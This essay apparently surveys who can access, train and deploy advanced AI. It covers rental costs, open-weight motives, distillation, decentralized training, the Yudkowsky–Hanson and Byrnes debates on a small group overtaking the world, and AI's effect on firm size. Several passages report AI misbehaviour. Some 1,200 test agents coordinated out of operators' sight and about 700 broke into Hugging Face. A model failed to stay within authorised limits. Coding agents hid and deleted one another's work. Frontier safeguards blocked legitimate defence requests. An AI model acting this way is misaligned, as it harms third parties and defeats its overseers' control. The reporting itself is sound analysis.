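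Spheron charged $53.92 an hour for eight B300s in November 2026, or about $1,300 a day and $472,000 a year. This was a "spot" price, for machines that the provider can usually take back at short notice. Older chips don't save money. Hyperstack, another cloud company, got K3 running on 32 H100s at $64 an hour. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes K3.1 Pro as K3 with further training, so it should need about the same hardware.

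Few individuals would rent these machines for themselves, because Moonshot sells K3.1 Pro's output at $10 per million tokens. An hour's rent of $53.92 would buy about 5.4 million tokens at that price, so renting is cheaper only if the machines produce more than roughly 1,500 tokens a second around the clock (ignoring what Moonshot charges for input). In vLLM's tests, a single user got between 118 and 370 tokens a second on 16 chips of the same generation. A hosting company can use the remaining capacity to serve other customers.

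A model for a home computer has to be far smaller. Alibaba's Qwen 3.8-27B has 27 billion weights, which take up 54 gigabytes at two bytes each but only about 14 at four bits. Nvidia's best graphics card for gamers, the RTX 5090, has 32 gigabytes.

| | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Qwen 3.8-27B |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | 2.8 trillion | 27 billion |
| Memory for the weights | about 1,560 GB | about 14 GB at four bits |
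| Hardware | eight B300 chips | one RTX 5090 |
| Price | $53.92 an hour to rent | under $2,500 to buy in 2025 |
| Score on Artificial Analysis's main index | 47 | 20 |

Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that a model running on one such card matched the frontier of 6 to 12 months earlier, but warned that the real lag might be longer because developers often tune small models to particular tests. The lag has probably grown since. In a talk summarised by AI Engineer (2026), Ahmad Osman forecast that a single RTX 5090 would run a model as good as GLM-5.2 in late 2027, about 18 months after GLM-5.2 came out. GLM-5.2 was three or four months behind the frontier at release, so a home user would then be nearly two years behind. Osman called his forecast conservative, so the wait may be shorter.

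### Who pays for open models

Even the home user depends on a large organisation. Somebody has to pay for training before there is a file to give away, and the donors of the strongest open-weight models are nearly all companies with many millions of dollars to spend. A 2026 analysis by the research firm RedMonk, which the Japanese site @IT summarises in @IT's *企業が使うAIモデル、1年半で6割超が「中国製」に*, found that almost all the largest and best came from China. RedMonk and other observers describe the following motives:

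- Alibaba and Google use their open-weight models to attract customers to their cloud services. Amazon, which also sells cloud computing, probably has the same reason for releasing Ergo.
- Nvidia gives away its Nemotron models because people who run models need chips.
- IBM sells consulting and software built around its Granite models.
- Moonshot, DeepSeek and Z.ai are younger companies for which open release is a way to win users. The Chinese government supports them and Alibaba, partly through a fund of about $8 billion, because it sees open-weight models as a means to lead the world in AI by 2030.

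None of these motives guarantees that companies will keep releasing their models' weights. Matt Garman, the head of Amazon's cloud business, said in 2025 that open-weight models cost a great deal to develop and often have no clear business behind them. Meta, once the best-known company releasing open-weight models, kept its Muse Spark model closed in April 2026, although it released an open-weight model, Muse Glimmer, in August. Moonshot made its licence stricter with K3. Alibaba lets anyone use the 27-billion-weight version of Qwen 3.8 freely but restricts commercial use of the 2.4-trillion-weight version. RedMonk found that companies were waiting longer between announcing a model and publishing its weights, increasingly for commercial reasons.

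The American government can also slow the Chinese companies that release their models. Tom's Hardware describes tighter rules on renting advanced chips to Chinese firms through data centres elsewhere in Asia, and cites a Reuters report that Z.ai had delayed releases because it lacked chips. It suggests that the lag behind frontier models could grow to nine months. If every company stopped releasing its models, people would keep the ones they had already downloaded, but those would fall further behind with each new frontier model.

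Distribution depends on a large company too. In September 2026 Nvidia confirmed that it was buying Hugging Face for $12.93 billion and promised to leave it open, The Next Web reported. Nvidia has a good commercial reason to keep that promise, since people who download models may buy or rent its chips to run them. It has less reason to help models that run best on a competitor's chips, such as the Huawei processors that DeepSeek is adopting. The purchase gives Nvidia influence over how people find models, but other sites can host the same files and Nvidia cannot recall copies that people already have.

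### Distillation

To distil a model, a company needs a large number of answers from the original model, or teacher, and a reasonably good model of its own to train on them. If the teacher's developer sells access, the company can buy the answers without the developer agreeing to their use in training. The company's model picks up skills shown in the answers, especially if they include the reasoning steps. It learns little about subjects that the questions didn't cover, and nothing directly about how the teacher was built.

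The teacher model's answers are cheap. RedMonk's comparison put Claude Fable 5 at about three times the cost of Kimi K3, which implies very roughly $45 per million output tokens. A billion tokens of answers would then cost about $45,000, far less than the teacher's developer spent.

American developers complain that Chinese companies have used distillation on a large scale, in breach of the developers' terms of service. Anthropic described new defences in October 2026, and leading companies now hide most of their models' reasoning. In late July, less than a week after Moonshot released K3, the White House stepped up its accusations of illicit distillation. It raised the possibility of sanctions and a ban on American companies using Chinese models.

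Several leading Chinese companies deny that distillation accounts for their progress. The complaints also have a narrow legal basis. Developers accuse distillers of breach of contract because it is unsettled whether copyright covers a model's weights. Anthropic's settlement with authors over pirated books weakens its position when it criticises others for taking material without permission, though it doesn't make the contract less binding.

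American industry mostly opposed a ban. Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, published an open letter against restrictions on open models, and 235 companies had signed it by the end of that week. Google and OpenAI signed a day late, and Anthropic did not sign. The signatories were defending access to open models, which many of them use or sell. A company can support that access and still object to distillation.

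It is still unclear how much distillation contributes to Chinese progress. If it were the main source, the lag should grow now that the American companies have better defences. But the rules on renting chips tightened at about the same time, so a longer lag could have either cause. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* raises distillation as a possible explanation for K3's weak results in a joint British and American test of hacking skills. That is plausible, because a distilled model can copy only what its teacher outputs, and commercial models refuse many requests for attack code. If so, distillation would transfer restricted skills much less well than ordinary ones.

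### Theft

Someone can steal a model's weights, possibly with help from one of the developer's employees. Stolen weights are as useful as openly released ones. In early 2023 Meta offered its first Llama model only to approved researchers, but within about two weeks somebody had posted the weights online for everyone.

The size of a model's weights gives its developer some protection against theft. A file as large as Kimi K3's takes three and a half hours to send at one gigabit per second and about 145 days at one megabit per second. A company that limits how much data can leave the machines holding its weights therefore has a good chance of noticing a theft before it is complete.

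Someone who steals a model's weights must still pay for the hardware to run it, like any other user, and will find it hard to sell access openly. Stolen weights are therefore most valuable to a government or a large criminal organisation with its own chips. A rival developer might gain more from stealing notes on training methods, which would help it build better models. Limiting outgoing data does little to protect these notes because they take up almost no space.

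### Paid access

Most people use the strongest models by paying the owner for access. The customer needs no special hardware and gets the newest version, but never receives the weights. Every request therefore depends on the owner, who can raise the price, refuse a question or close the account.

In 2026 model owners began to restrict access more. On September 3, OpenAI started offering GPT-6 Astra to selected organisations, before most paying customers could use it. The public version refuses advanced hacking requests, and Axios reported that only a small group of testers would get the model's full hacking abilities. Google also restricted access to Gemini 4 Argon at first. Reuters reported that OpenAI shelved the public release of the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, after the model failed to stay reliably within its authorised limits in internal tests.

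These restrictions were for safety, but an owner can also cut off a customer for business reasons. In August OpenAI said it intended to end access for Cursor, a maker of programming tools, after SpaceX, which also owns a competing AI developer, bought it.

Restrictions can also block legitimate requests. When attackers broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, the company asked closed frontier models for help with its defence. According to RedMonk, the models' safeguards blocked the requests, so Hugging Face used one of Z.ai's open-weight GLM models instead.

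## Whether a small group could build advanced AI by a cheaper route

A small group would have to train its own models to stop depending on the companies that train them. It cannot afford to do this the way the leading companies do, but it could pool computers with many other people or look for a method that needs much less compute.

### Pooling scattered computers

Developers normally train a model in one place because the chips have to exchange so much data. Each group of chips holds a copy of the model and works on its own share of the text. At every step, each group calculates a change to every weight, and the groups exchange and average all these changes so that the copies stay identical. Machines in a data centre exchange tens of gigabytes a second, according to Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues (2026), in *Agora*. A typical home connection uploads about 60 megabits a second, which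 is thousands of times slower.

Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) calculates how long it would take to train DeepSeek-V3 over home internet connections. Sending and receiving a 32-bit change for each of the model's 671 billion parameters takes about eight days. Training requires about 235,000 such exchanges, so the run would last roughly 5,000 years.

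In 2023 Arthur Douillard and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed a partial solution called DiLoCo. Each participant trains a separate copy of the model for up to 500 steps before they average their results, and the final model is only slightly worse. Even with 500 times less traffic, training DeepSeek-V3 would still take ten years, so participants also compress the data they send.

*Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi et al., 2026) describes what appears to be the largest finished run of this kind, measured by compute. Participants averaged their copies of the model every 30 steps and sent only the largest 1/64 of their changes. Each change they sent took 14 bits (2 for its size and 12 for its position). Sending all 64 changes in full would have taken 2,048 bits (64 × 32), so this reduced traffic 146-fold, or about 4,400-fold when combined with the less frequent averaging. Participants kept a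 record of what they hadn't sent and added most of it to the next round.

Averaging less often lowers quality, because the copies drift apart. Going from one participant to eight lowers quality as much as dividing the compute by 1.5. If that pattern continued, 10,000 participants would need about six times as much compute as a data centre to get the same result. *SPICE* (2026) reports that exchanging fewer values with more partners limits this loss, so the real figure may be lower.

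DiLoCo also requires every participant to hold the whole model, so home computers can't use it to train large models. Pluralis Research, the company behind Agora, instead split its model into seven stages. Each machine held one stage, compressed its results about 100-fold, and passed them to a machine holding the next stage.

The table shows four of the largest runs. The compute figures come from multiplying weights by tokens by six, as in the earlier estimates.

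| Run | Developer | Weights | Tokens | Compute (FLOP) | Participants |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | Prime Intellect | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 6 × 10²² | up to 14 at once |
| Consilience | Nous Research | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | 2.9 × 10²³ | approved participants only |
| Covenant-72B | Covenant AI | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 4.8 × 10²³ | at least 70, up to 20 at once |
| Pluralis-8B | Pluralis Research | 8.6 billion | 500 billion | 2.6 × 10²² | 330 machines |

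Joining the Covenant-72B run required no permission. A program tested whether each contribution improved the model, and participants earned rewards through a blockchain. But each participant needed at least eight of Nvidia's B200 chips, a set that TAO Daily's *Macrocosmos’ Orion-100B Raises the Ceiling for Decentralized AI Training* prices at $50 an hour, or $36,000 a month. Participants probably also needed a much faster connection than a household has. Lidin and colleagues give a download limit of 500 megabits a second, but each participant had to download about 2 gigabytes from each of about 16 others during a 70-second pause, which requires more than 3 gigabits a second.

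The finished model beat Meta's 2023 model, Llama 2 70B, on two of seven tests and did worse on the other five. Meta had trained its model on nearly twice as much text. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote that people would have been pleased with such a model in 2023 or 2024 but might find it a bit old-fashioned in 2026 (Clark (2026), in *ImportAI 449*).

Pluralis-8B comes closer to the popular idea of pooling, because most of its contributors used consumer graphics cards over ordinary internet connections. Although machines joined 669 times and left 607 times in 40 days, the network trained with 63 percent of the efficiency of an H100 cluster. But the training run used only about a twentieth of Covenant-72B's compute.

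A third project, Orion-100B, has more weights than any model in the table. Cruz says in *Orion-100B* that the model trained at about 65 percent of data-centre speed, and calls it an early run. TAO Daily reports that it used 48 of Nvidia's older A100 chips in five data centres. At 30 percent of their peak speed, those chips would need more than three years to do as much arithmetic as training Covenant-72B took. Orion-100B shows that the method works on a model of that size, but it is little evidence of how much compute a network can gather.

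### How far pooling can grow

Networks like these are still a long way behind the frontier. Epoch AI estimates that xAI's Grok 4, a frontier model of 2025, took about 1,000 times as much compute as the largest pooled runs. At $2 per chip-hour and 35 percent utilisation, renting as much compute as Covenant-72B used would have cost less than $1 million. Fair Observer's *You Don’t Need Data Centers to Win the AI Race* (2026), an opinion article, nevertheless describes such networks as a third competitor that is closing the gap faster than either the United States or China.

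A single donor can provide more compute than dozens of participants pooling theirs. In September 2026 the open research project Marin began training a model with 535 billion weights, 23 billion of them active for each token, on 18 trillion tokens. Open Athena's *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched* (2026) credits a gift of compute from the foundation of Nvidia's Jensen Huang and his wife Lori. The planned run will use about 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, five times as much as the 70 or more participants in Covenant-72B contributed together.

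Pooled runs have grown quickly, though. Epoch AI found that their compute had increased 600,000-fold since 2020, or about 20-fold a year, compared with 5-fold for frontier runs. If both trends continued, pooled runs would catch up after about five and a half years. Epoch AI doubts that they can continue for so long, and looks at two earlier networks to judge how large a pool might become:

- Folding@home, in which volunteers simulated proteins, reached 2.43 × 10¹⁸ operations a second at its peak. A hundred days at that speed gives about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, roughly what GPT-4 took.
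- Bitcoin miners own equipment worth about $30 billion. The same money spent on AI chips could support a run of 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP, enough for a frontier model in 2025.

On this basis, Epoch AI thinks pooled runs could use 50 to 5,000 times more compute than they do now, but does not expect them to reach the frontier this decade. The lower end of that range is easier to believe. Bitcoin miners' machines can't train AI models, so the comparison with Bitcoin shows only how much people will invest when the network pays them. Participants in Covenant-72B's training were paid too, but fewer joined than planned, so its developers had to lengthen the training schedule.

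Better ways to train over slow links would help small groups, but large companies could use them as well, so the most advanced models would improve too. Epoch AI's *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training* estimates that even in a data centre, moving data becomes the main obstacle to a three-month run beyond about 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* sketches a 10-gigawatt run across a dozen sites thousands of kilometres apart.

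Pooling suits some later stages of training better. In reinforcement learning, many machines can generate attempts at a problem independently and send back only the results. Prime Intellect used more than 800 machines this way for INTELLECT-2, but went back to a centralised cluster for its larger successor, INTELLECT-3.

### The debate between Yudkowsky and Hanson

Pooling spreads the cost of a frontier model over many people without reducing it much. A better method could reduce the cost, and some people think the reduction could be large enough to put a small project ahead of everyone else.

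Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer who co-founded an institute to study the risks of advanced AI, and Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, debated whether a small group could build advanced AI on the blog Overcoming Bias in 2008. Yudkowsky thought a small team might find the few insights that general intelligence requires. Its program could then improve its own design, use the better design to find further improvements, and overtake the rest of the world within weeks or even days. To show that a small change in design can greatly increase ability, he pointed out that humans went to the Moon with brains only modestly different from those of chimpanzees.

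Hanson replied that progress usually comes from many small innovations made in different places. Innovators sell their work or others copy it, so no single team gets far ahead. He also expected a useful AI to need a huge stock of detailed knowledge, which a small team could not assemble alone. One of his examples was the laboratory of Douglas Engelbart, the inventor of the computer mouse. In the 1960s it built computer tools partly to get better at building tools. The tools were excellent and influential, but the laboratory never outgrew the rest of the economy.

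Hanson and Yudkowsky disagreed mainly about whether intelligence depends on a few large insights or many small ones, and about how quickly others can copy an advance. The later history of language models partly supports both. Companies spent heavily to train them on an enormous amount of human writing, which is closer to what Hanson expected. But one fairly simple design learned law, programming and mathematics, which fits Yudkowsky's view better.

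### Byrnes's brain in a box

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, revived the idea that a small project could overtake the rest of the world in *Foom & Doom 1* (2025). He accepts that building language models requires large companies, but expects a different method to replace these models. His argument has four steps.

The human brain shows that a compact method for general intelligence exists. The instructions for building a brain must fit in the genome, which is small, and little evolution separates humans from chimpanzees. Humans learned to farm and to build rockets with the same brain design, although neither task existed when it evolved. Byrnes concludes that intelligence has a "simple(ish) core" that nobody has yet discovered.

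Second, language models lack this core. He thinks their ability comes almost entirely from imitating human text, which limits them to roughly what people already know. His test is whether an AI could start a company and build it up to $1 billion a year in revenue with no human help, and he doubts that a language model will ever pass it.

Third, the new method would need very little compute, perhaps one gaming graphics card, even for training. Fourth, by Byrnes's estimate, it would take only 0 to 30 person-years of further research to get from the method's first impressive results to superintelligence, meaning AI that works things out much better and faster than people in nearly every field. A system that can't imitate people has to reach human-level understanding by itself, and he expects whatever gets it that far to take it further. He compares it to AlphaZero, which learned board games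 by playing against itself. Getting it to the level of a skilled human took a lot of work, but getting it well beyond that took little more.

In Byrnes's account, unlike Yudkowsky's, the program doesn't have to redesign itself. Byrnes expects the whole change to take at most about two years, and thinks tens of thousands of people or organisations could then train such a system from scratch.

### What the brain implies about cost

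A human brain runs on about 20 watts. Over 20 years it uses about 3,500 kilowatt-hours, which would cost about $250 at 7 cents per kilowatt-hour. A physical system can therefore learn as much as an adult knows on very little energy, though this does not show that a silicon chip can.

Researchers compare brains with chips by estimating how much arithmetic a computer would need to do the brain's work. Byrnes's *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* (2023) starts from a report by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith. Carlsmith multiplied the number of connections between brain cells by how often signals cross them, which gives 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ signals a second, and allowed 1 to 100 operations for each signal. Byrnes argued for the low end of both ranges and judged 10¹⁴ operations a second to be more than enough.

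He thinks the true requirement could be about 100 times lower, because a programmer who understood the brain's method wouldn't have to imitate each cell. Similarly, a laptop can multiply two numbers directly, or it can do far more work to get the same answer by simulating every transistor in a pocket calculator.

The next table multiplies these estimates by 20 years and prices the result at $2 per H100-hour and 35 percent utilisation.

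| Estimate | Operations a second | Equivalent in H100s at peak speed | Cost of 20 years' worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bottom of Carlsmith's range | 10¹³ | 0.01 | $10,000 |
| Byrnes | 10¹⁴ | 0.1 | $100,000 |
| Top of Carlsmith's range | 10¹⁷ | 100 | $100 million |

Nearly anyone with savings could pay the lowest sum, but most small groups couldn't pay the highest, so brain comparisons can't settle who could afford to train such a system. Even in the last row, a small company could afford to run one, at about $200 an hour for 100 chips.

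The table also assumes that a machine could learn from about as much experience as a person. Byrnes points out that the ratio of training compute to running compute is about ten million times lower for brains than for language models, if developers keep building those models as they do now. He has no good explanation for the difference. Evolution may account for some of it by giving brains a well-tuned starting point. Byrnes thinks a few programmers could find the equivalent settings by trial and error, but nobody has done so.

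### Objections to Byrnes

Paul Christiano, an AI researcher who has debated Yudkowsky on this subject, argues that people rarely overlook a hugely profitable breakthrough, so if a far better method existed, somebody would probably have already found a weak version and made money from it. Byrnes concedes that such oversights are rare, but gives examples including wheels on suitcases and the original Bitcoin. He also mentions the Riemann Hypothesis, a problem about prime numbers that had remained unsolved despite a $1 million prize.

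Zvi Mowshowitz reported in *AI #196* in November 2026 that Anthropic's Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpoge had since proved that example. This supports Byrnes in one way, because an important result had gone undiscovered for more than a century although many talented people wanted it. But a large company's language model helped produce the proof, which took 76,000 lines of computer-checked code even after Anthropic had shortened it from 17.4 million. This makes it harder to argue that language models can't go beyond existing human knowledge.

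OpenAI's figures also count against Byrnes's claim that language models get nearly all their power from imitation. The company published measurements of how well its models predict text after the first stage of training. Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that the results differ little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years apart. If so, most of the progress between those models must have come from later training, including practice at reasoning. The measurements use little text and may be unreliable, but the overall pattern fits the rise of reasoning models. This doesn't show that a language model could pass Byrnes's company test.

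Others object that large firms would copy a new method and run it on far more chips. If training took $100,000 of compute, about 150 H100 chips could finish it in two weeks. OpenAI's computing power at the end of 2025 could have supported more than 11,000 such runs at once. Byrnes doesn't deny that a larger system would be more capable, but he answers that a small group's system could still be dangerous, for instance by helping to cause a pandemic, and that large organisations might fail to prevent it.

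That is a serious point about danger, but it doesn't show that a small group could stay ahead. To stay ahead, the group would have to finish before anyone else learned the method. Byrnes thinks this is possible because the last steps might take weeks. But he also says that researchers working on new methods publish their papers and code, which large firms can read too. A method simple enough for tens of thousands of people to use would also be difficult to keep secret.

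Finding the method could also cost far more than using it once. Final training runs used only a small part of OpenAI's research compute, and failed attempts accounted for nearly all the spending in Epoch AI's Erdős test. If each full trial of a brain-like method cost $100,000, a thousand failures would cost $100 million. Small experiments can also mislead. For example, the Transformer's advantage over the older LSTM grew as researchers used more compute.

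Byrnes replies that most experimenting already happens on small clusters, and that a start-up or a university group could find a method that gets much more out of the same compute. Researchers who got stuck could consult about 100,000 papers on how the brain works. He also thinks language models improved through a long series of steps because they depend on large amounts of data and compute, which a brain-like system wouldn't. This is reasonable if he is right about the cost of a trial. But by his own account, decades of work and billions of dollars have gone into trying to understand the brain's method without success, so a small group that finally worked it out would owe much of its result to that spending.

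### What evidence would settle it

Byrnes's case would be much stronger if somebody trained a system on a few chips, without a large body of human text, and it learned language and several unrelated skills. Rapid improvement from a few months' work by a small team would support his estimate of how little research remains. His case would also be stronger if language models still could not manage large projects alone after a long period of continued spending.

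His second step would be wrong if a language model founded and ran a large company without help. His argument would also be weaker if new methods kept bringing moderate gains that only developers with a lot of compute could exploit, or if a promising brain-like system improved slowly for years after its first impressive results.

Byrnes expects the method to look unimpressive until shortly before it succeeds, so the absence of such a system today is only weak evidence against him. In the meantime, it is easier to observe how quickly large firms copy a small group's advances. If they can reproduce an unpublished advance within weeks, the group has little chance of overtaking them, even if it built the system first. A group that kept its advance secret for a year or two would have the time that Byrnes's scenario requires.

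## Whether AI makes productive organisations smaller or larger

A small group that cannot build a frontier model can still use one. AI agents are models that carry out multi-step tasks on a computer. If they can do the work of employees, a few people might be able to do work that used to take a large company. Agents might also help large companies grow larger.

### Coase's question

In 1937 the British economist Ronald Coase asked why firms exist when people could buy each piece of work from one another, and why one giant firm doesn't employ everyone. He answered by comparing the cost of buying work on the market with the cost of organising it inside a firm. Buying means finding suppliers, agreeing prices and writing contracts. Employing people avoids much of that, but somebody has to organise them, which gets harder as the firm grows. A firm should therefore expand until organising one more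 task inside costs as much as buying it outside.

AI agents that find suppliers and negotiate contracts would make it cheaper to buy from outside, so firms could be smaller. Firms could instead be larger if agents worked together inside them without confusion, because that would lower the cost of internal coordination. Imas, Koh and Legg, who all work at Google DeepMind, concentrate on costs inside the firm in *Organizing Intelligence* (2026). They stress that their results are scenarios from a theoretical model rather than forecasts.

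### Competence and coordination

In the model, every worker, human or AI, has two kinds of ability. Competence is skill at the work itself, such as coding or writing. Coordination is the ability to work with others, which includes passing on information accurately and pursuing the firm's aims rather than one's own. Imas and colleagues illustrate the difference with this formula:

output per worker = *L* × e^(1.75*m*/(1 + *m*)) × (1 + *m*)^(*y* − 1)

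Here *L* is the firm's competence, *m* is the number of workers and *y* is their average coordination. The middle factor is the gain from dividing up the work, which rises quickly while the firm is small and then levels off. If *y* is below 1, the last factor is the loss from having more colleagues to deal with.

Output per worker peaks where the next worker would add as much to the loss as to the gain. Setting the rate of change to zero gives

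best size = 1.75 / (1 − *y*) − 1

Competence does not affect the best size, because it multiplies output by the same factor at every size. The table shows the best size, and output per worker at that size, for two levels of competence.

| Average coordination | Best size | Output per worker, competence 5 | Output per worker, competence 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 6 | 13.8 | 27.6 |
| 0.90 | 16.5 | 19.6 | 39.1 |
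| 0.97 | about 57 | 24.7 | 49.4 |
| 1 | no limit | approaches 28.8 | approaches 57.5 |

Doubling competence doubles output but does not change the best firm size. Raising coordination from 0.75 to 0.97 makes the best firm size more than nine times as large. With coordination of 0.75 and competence of 5, twelve people produce 165.3 in two firms of six and 158.9 in one firm of twelve.

Size in this model counts copies of an AI as well as people, so a "large" firm could have very few employees. The numbers mean little, since Imas and colleagues call the formula a little "ad hoc" and real companies are far larger than the table suggests (Ford employed 317,000 people in 1964). But the example does show that a test of how well a model codes or writes, however difficult, cannot directly predict the future size of firms.

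### Why firms could shrink before they grow

When AI becomes more competent, a firm may have reason to replace some of its members with AI, which can change its best size even though greater competence alone does not. Suppose the firm of six, with coordination of 0.75, can rent AI copies that are very good at the work but have coordination of only 0.65. If copies make up half of the firm, average coordination falls to 0.70 and the best size falls to 4.8 members, 2.4 of them people. The worse coordination lowers output per member by about 9 percent, so the change is worthwhile if the copies raise the firm's competence by at least 10 percent and cost no more than the workers they replace.

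Better coordination would instead make firms larger. Imas and colleagues argue that human organisations become less efficient as they grow because people have limited attention, lose tacit knowledge when they hand work over, and have their own careers to consider. Copies of one model may escape these limits, since they have identical weights, can pass on all their working files and can pursue the same objective. If the members of an AI-only firm had coordination of 0.99, its best size would be 174. With coordination above 1, there is no best size, because output per worker keeps rising as the firm grows.

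In a large market, one AI firm would then supply almost everything. Firms staffed by people could survive in a small market, since such a market could not absorb so much output. If AI coordination kept improving, the giant firm would shrink, because it would need fewer copies to meet demand.

The change could also be abrupt. In one version of the example, twelve human specialists all have work until AI coordination reaches about 0.85. At that point, firms made up only of AI become cheaper than firms of people, and all twelve specialists lose their jobs at once, even though AI has improved only slightly.

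Imas and colleagues list several things that would probably prevent a single firm from taking over, including regulation, competition among AI providers and shortages of capacity. They also leave the company that supplies the AI out of their model, and assume that any firm can rent as many copies as it wants at a fixed price. If the largest firm did become the most efficient, a company with its own models and chips would be a strong candidate to be that firm, since it would not have to pay another company's profit margin.

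### How well AI agents coordinate

Imas and colleagues collect evidence suggesting that current agents are still on the first part of this path, where AI is competent but coordinates badly. They cite Cemri and colleagues (2025), who found that teams of AI agents failed on 41 to 87 percent of tasks because agents misunderstood one another, lost information when handing over work or failed to check it properly. Kim and colleagues (2025) found that adding agents made performance on step-by-step planning 39 to 70 percent worse, and that agents working without central control could multiply an early error up to 17-fold.

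Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, estimated in 2026 that the output of a team of agents grows in proportion to its size raised to a power between 0.48 and 0.68. Ten agents would then produce 3 to 5 times as much as one. That power corresponds to *y* in the formula, so the best size for an AI-only team would be between two and five agents. Imas and colleagues point out that Ord's estimate ignores speed. A team that produces four times as much in the same time may be worth ten times the cost to a customer in a hurry.

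The failure rates come from studies published in 2025, and models have improved greatly since. But Noam Brown, a researcher at OpenAI, said in September 2026 that agents trained together still tend to end up working separately. He attributed less than 10 percent of recent breakthroughs to coordination between agents.

Imas and colleagues also count the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 as a failure of coordination. OpenAI was testing about 1,200 agents that it had meant to keep apart. The agents set up a message board, exchanged some 70,000 messages and spread false beliefs about how the test would score them. About 700 of them then broke into Hugging Face's systems. The agents failed at their assigned task, but 700 of them joined in a difficult operation that nobody had organised. The incident is therefore weak evidence that agents cannot coordinate, and better evidence that their operators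 could not control what they coordinated on.

### One engineer and half a million lines of code

A striking example of a small team doing a large team's work is the rewriting of Bun, a program that runs JavaScript code outside a web browser. Jarred Sumner wrote the first version alone in a year, before AI coding tools were any help. By 2026 it had grown to 535,496 lines in the programming language Zig. Users kept running into crashes and memory leaks, and Rust, another language, would catch many of the bugs behind them before the program ran. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Sumner (2026) estimated that the translation would take a small team of engineers a full year, but he did it in 11 days in May by supervising agents based on Anthropic's Claude.

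Much of Sumner's work was organising. He spent about three hours working out rules for translating Zig into Rust with Claude, which wrote them down as a guide for the other agents. He tried the method on three files before starting on all 1,448. Within about two minutes the agents were hiding and deleting one another's unfinished work. He banned the commands responsible and divided the job among four separate copies of the code, with 16 agents on each. For every file, one agent wrote the new version and two others looked for mistakes.

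The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* reports that translating Bun into Rust took about two days. None of the new code worked at first. The agents took about another 12 hours to fix some 1,600 errors that stopped the program from being built, then kept working until it passed all of Bun's existing tests. The new version soon went into wide use. In July the programmer Willison (2026) found the names of 563 of Bun's Rust files in his copy of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool.

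This job was unusually suitable for agents. The old program showed exactly what the new one had to do, and Bun's tests, which make about a million checks, could be run on either version. The work also came in 1,448 pieces that agents could translate mostly on their own, so it needed less coordination than designing a new program would. Sumner did most of the coordination that was needed. In the model's terms, he was the coordinator of a team of about 65 rather than a team of one.

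His method also raises a doubt about the idea that copies of a model will coordinate well because they can share everything. Sumner gave the reviewing agents only the changed code, without the writing agent's reasoning, and told them to assume the code was wrong, because an agent tends to defend what it has written. An organisation of identical copies may need to restrict what its members tell one another, much as a company keeps its auditors separate from its accountants.

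Sumner also relied on Anthropic's resources. The company had bought Bun in December 2025, partly because Claude Code runs on it, and he was an employee. He used a version of Claude Fable 5 that Anthropic had not yet released, so an outside engineer could not have done the same job with it that month. The year-long estimate that he compares with his 11 days is his own, and his employer benefits from the comparison.

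### More code than people can review

A single project chosen by the person who ran it cannot show what happens in an ordinary company. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer told them to double their output, measured in pull requests, within a year. A pull request is a proposed change to a program, which a colleague normally reviews before it is added.

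The company reached its target in the tenth month. Developers averaged 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026. Some of that increase would have happened anyway, so He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after starting to use AI with other developers' output in the same months. Their preferred estimate is that AI made developers 46 percent more productive by this measure. Two stricter methods gave average gains of about 14 and 18 percent, neither statistically significant at the usual level. He and colleagues think these methods understate a gain that grows with practice.

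The typical pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, so developers did not meet the target simply by cutting their work into smaller pieces. The share of changes that the company later had to undo did not rise. But human reviewers could not keep up. Each had to handle twice as many pull requests, and the share that any human reviewed fell from 89 to 68 percent. The share with a written comment from a human fell from about 39 to 21 percent, while the share that automated reviewers looked at rose from 19 to 84 percent.

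The company did not shrink. Its total pull requests grew 3.1-fold while output per developer grew 2.09-fold, which implies that the number of developers submitting changes rose by about half. A firm whose engineers become more productive may decide to build more rather than employ fewer people, at least while its market is growing.

Start-ups may gain more from AI than older firms because all their code is new. Adopting AI raised output by 44 percent in code the company had started since 2022, but by only 12 percent in older code, a gain too small to distinguish from chance. However, the newer code also used more modern languages, which may be why the tools worked better on it.

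Reviewers outside this company face this pressure too. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined publicly available AI projects from 224 organisations and found that humans reviewed pull requests with signs of AI authorship less often than others, typically by about 8 percentage points. The gap disappeared when the results were weighted by contributor rather than by pull request, so a few very heavy users of AI may account for most of it.

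Review is one of several steps between writing code and giving people a working product. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, measured AI's effect at each step for more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They compared each developer who started using AI with a similarly active developer from a year earlier. The table shows the combined effect of three generations of tools: programs that complete a line of code, agents that work alongside the developer, and agents that work alone.

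| Measure | Output after adopting AI, compared with before |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases (finished versions) | 1.3 times |

Demirer and colleagues explain the pattern by saying that human effort is a weak link. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between what AI produces and the human work that follows, which means that more of one is a poor replacement for the other. If the two matter equally, this value gives

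output = (½*A*^(−3) + ½*H*^(−3))^(−1/3)

where *A* is the amount of code and *H* the human effort spent on checking and releasing it. Both start at 1. Doubling the code raises output by 21 percent. Ten times as much code raises it by about 26 percent, and no amount of code can raise it much further unless *H* increases as well.

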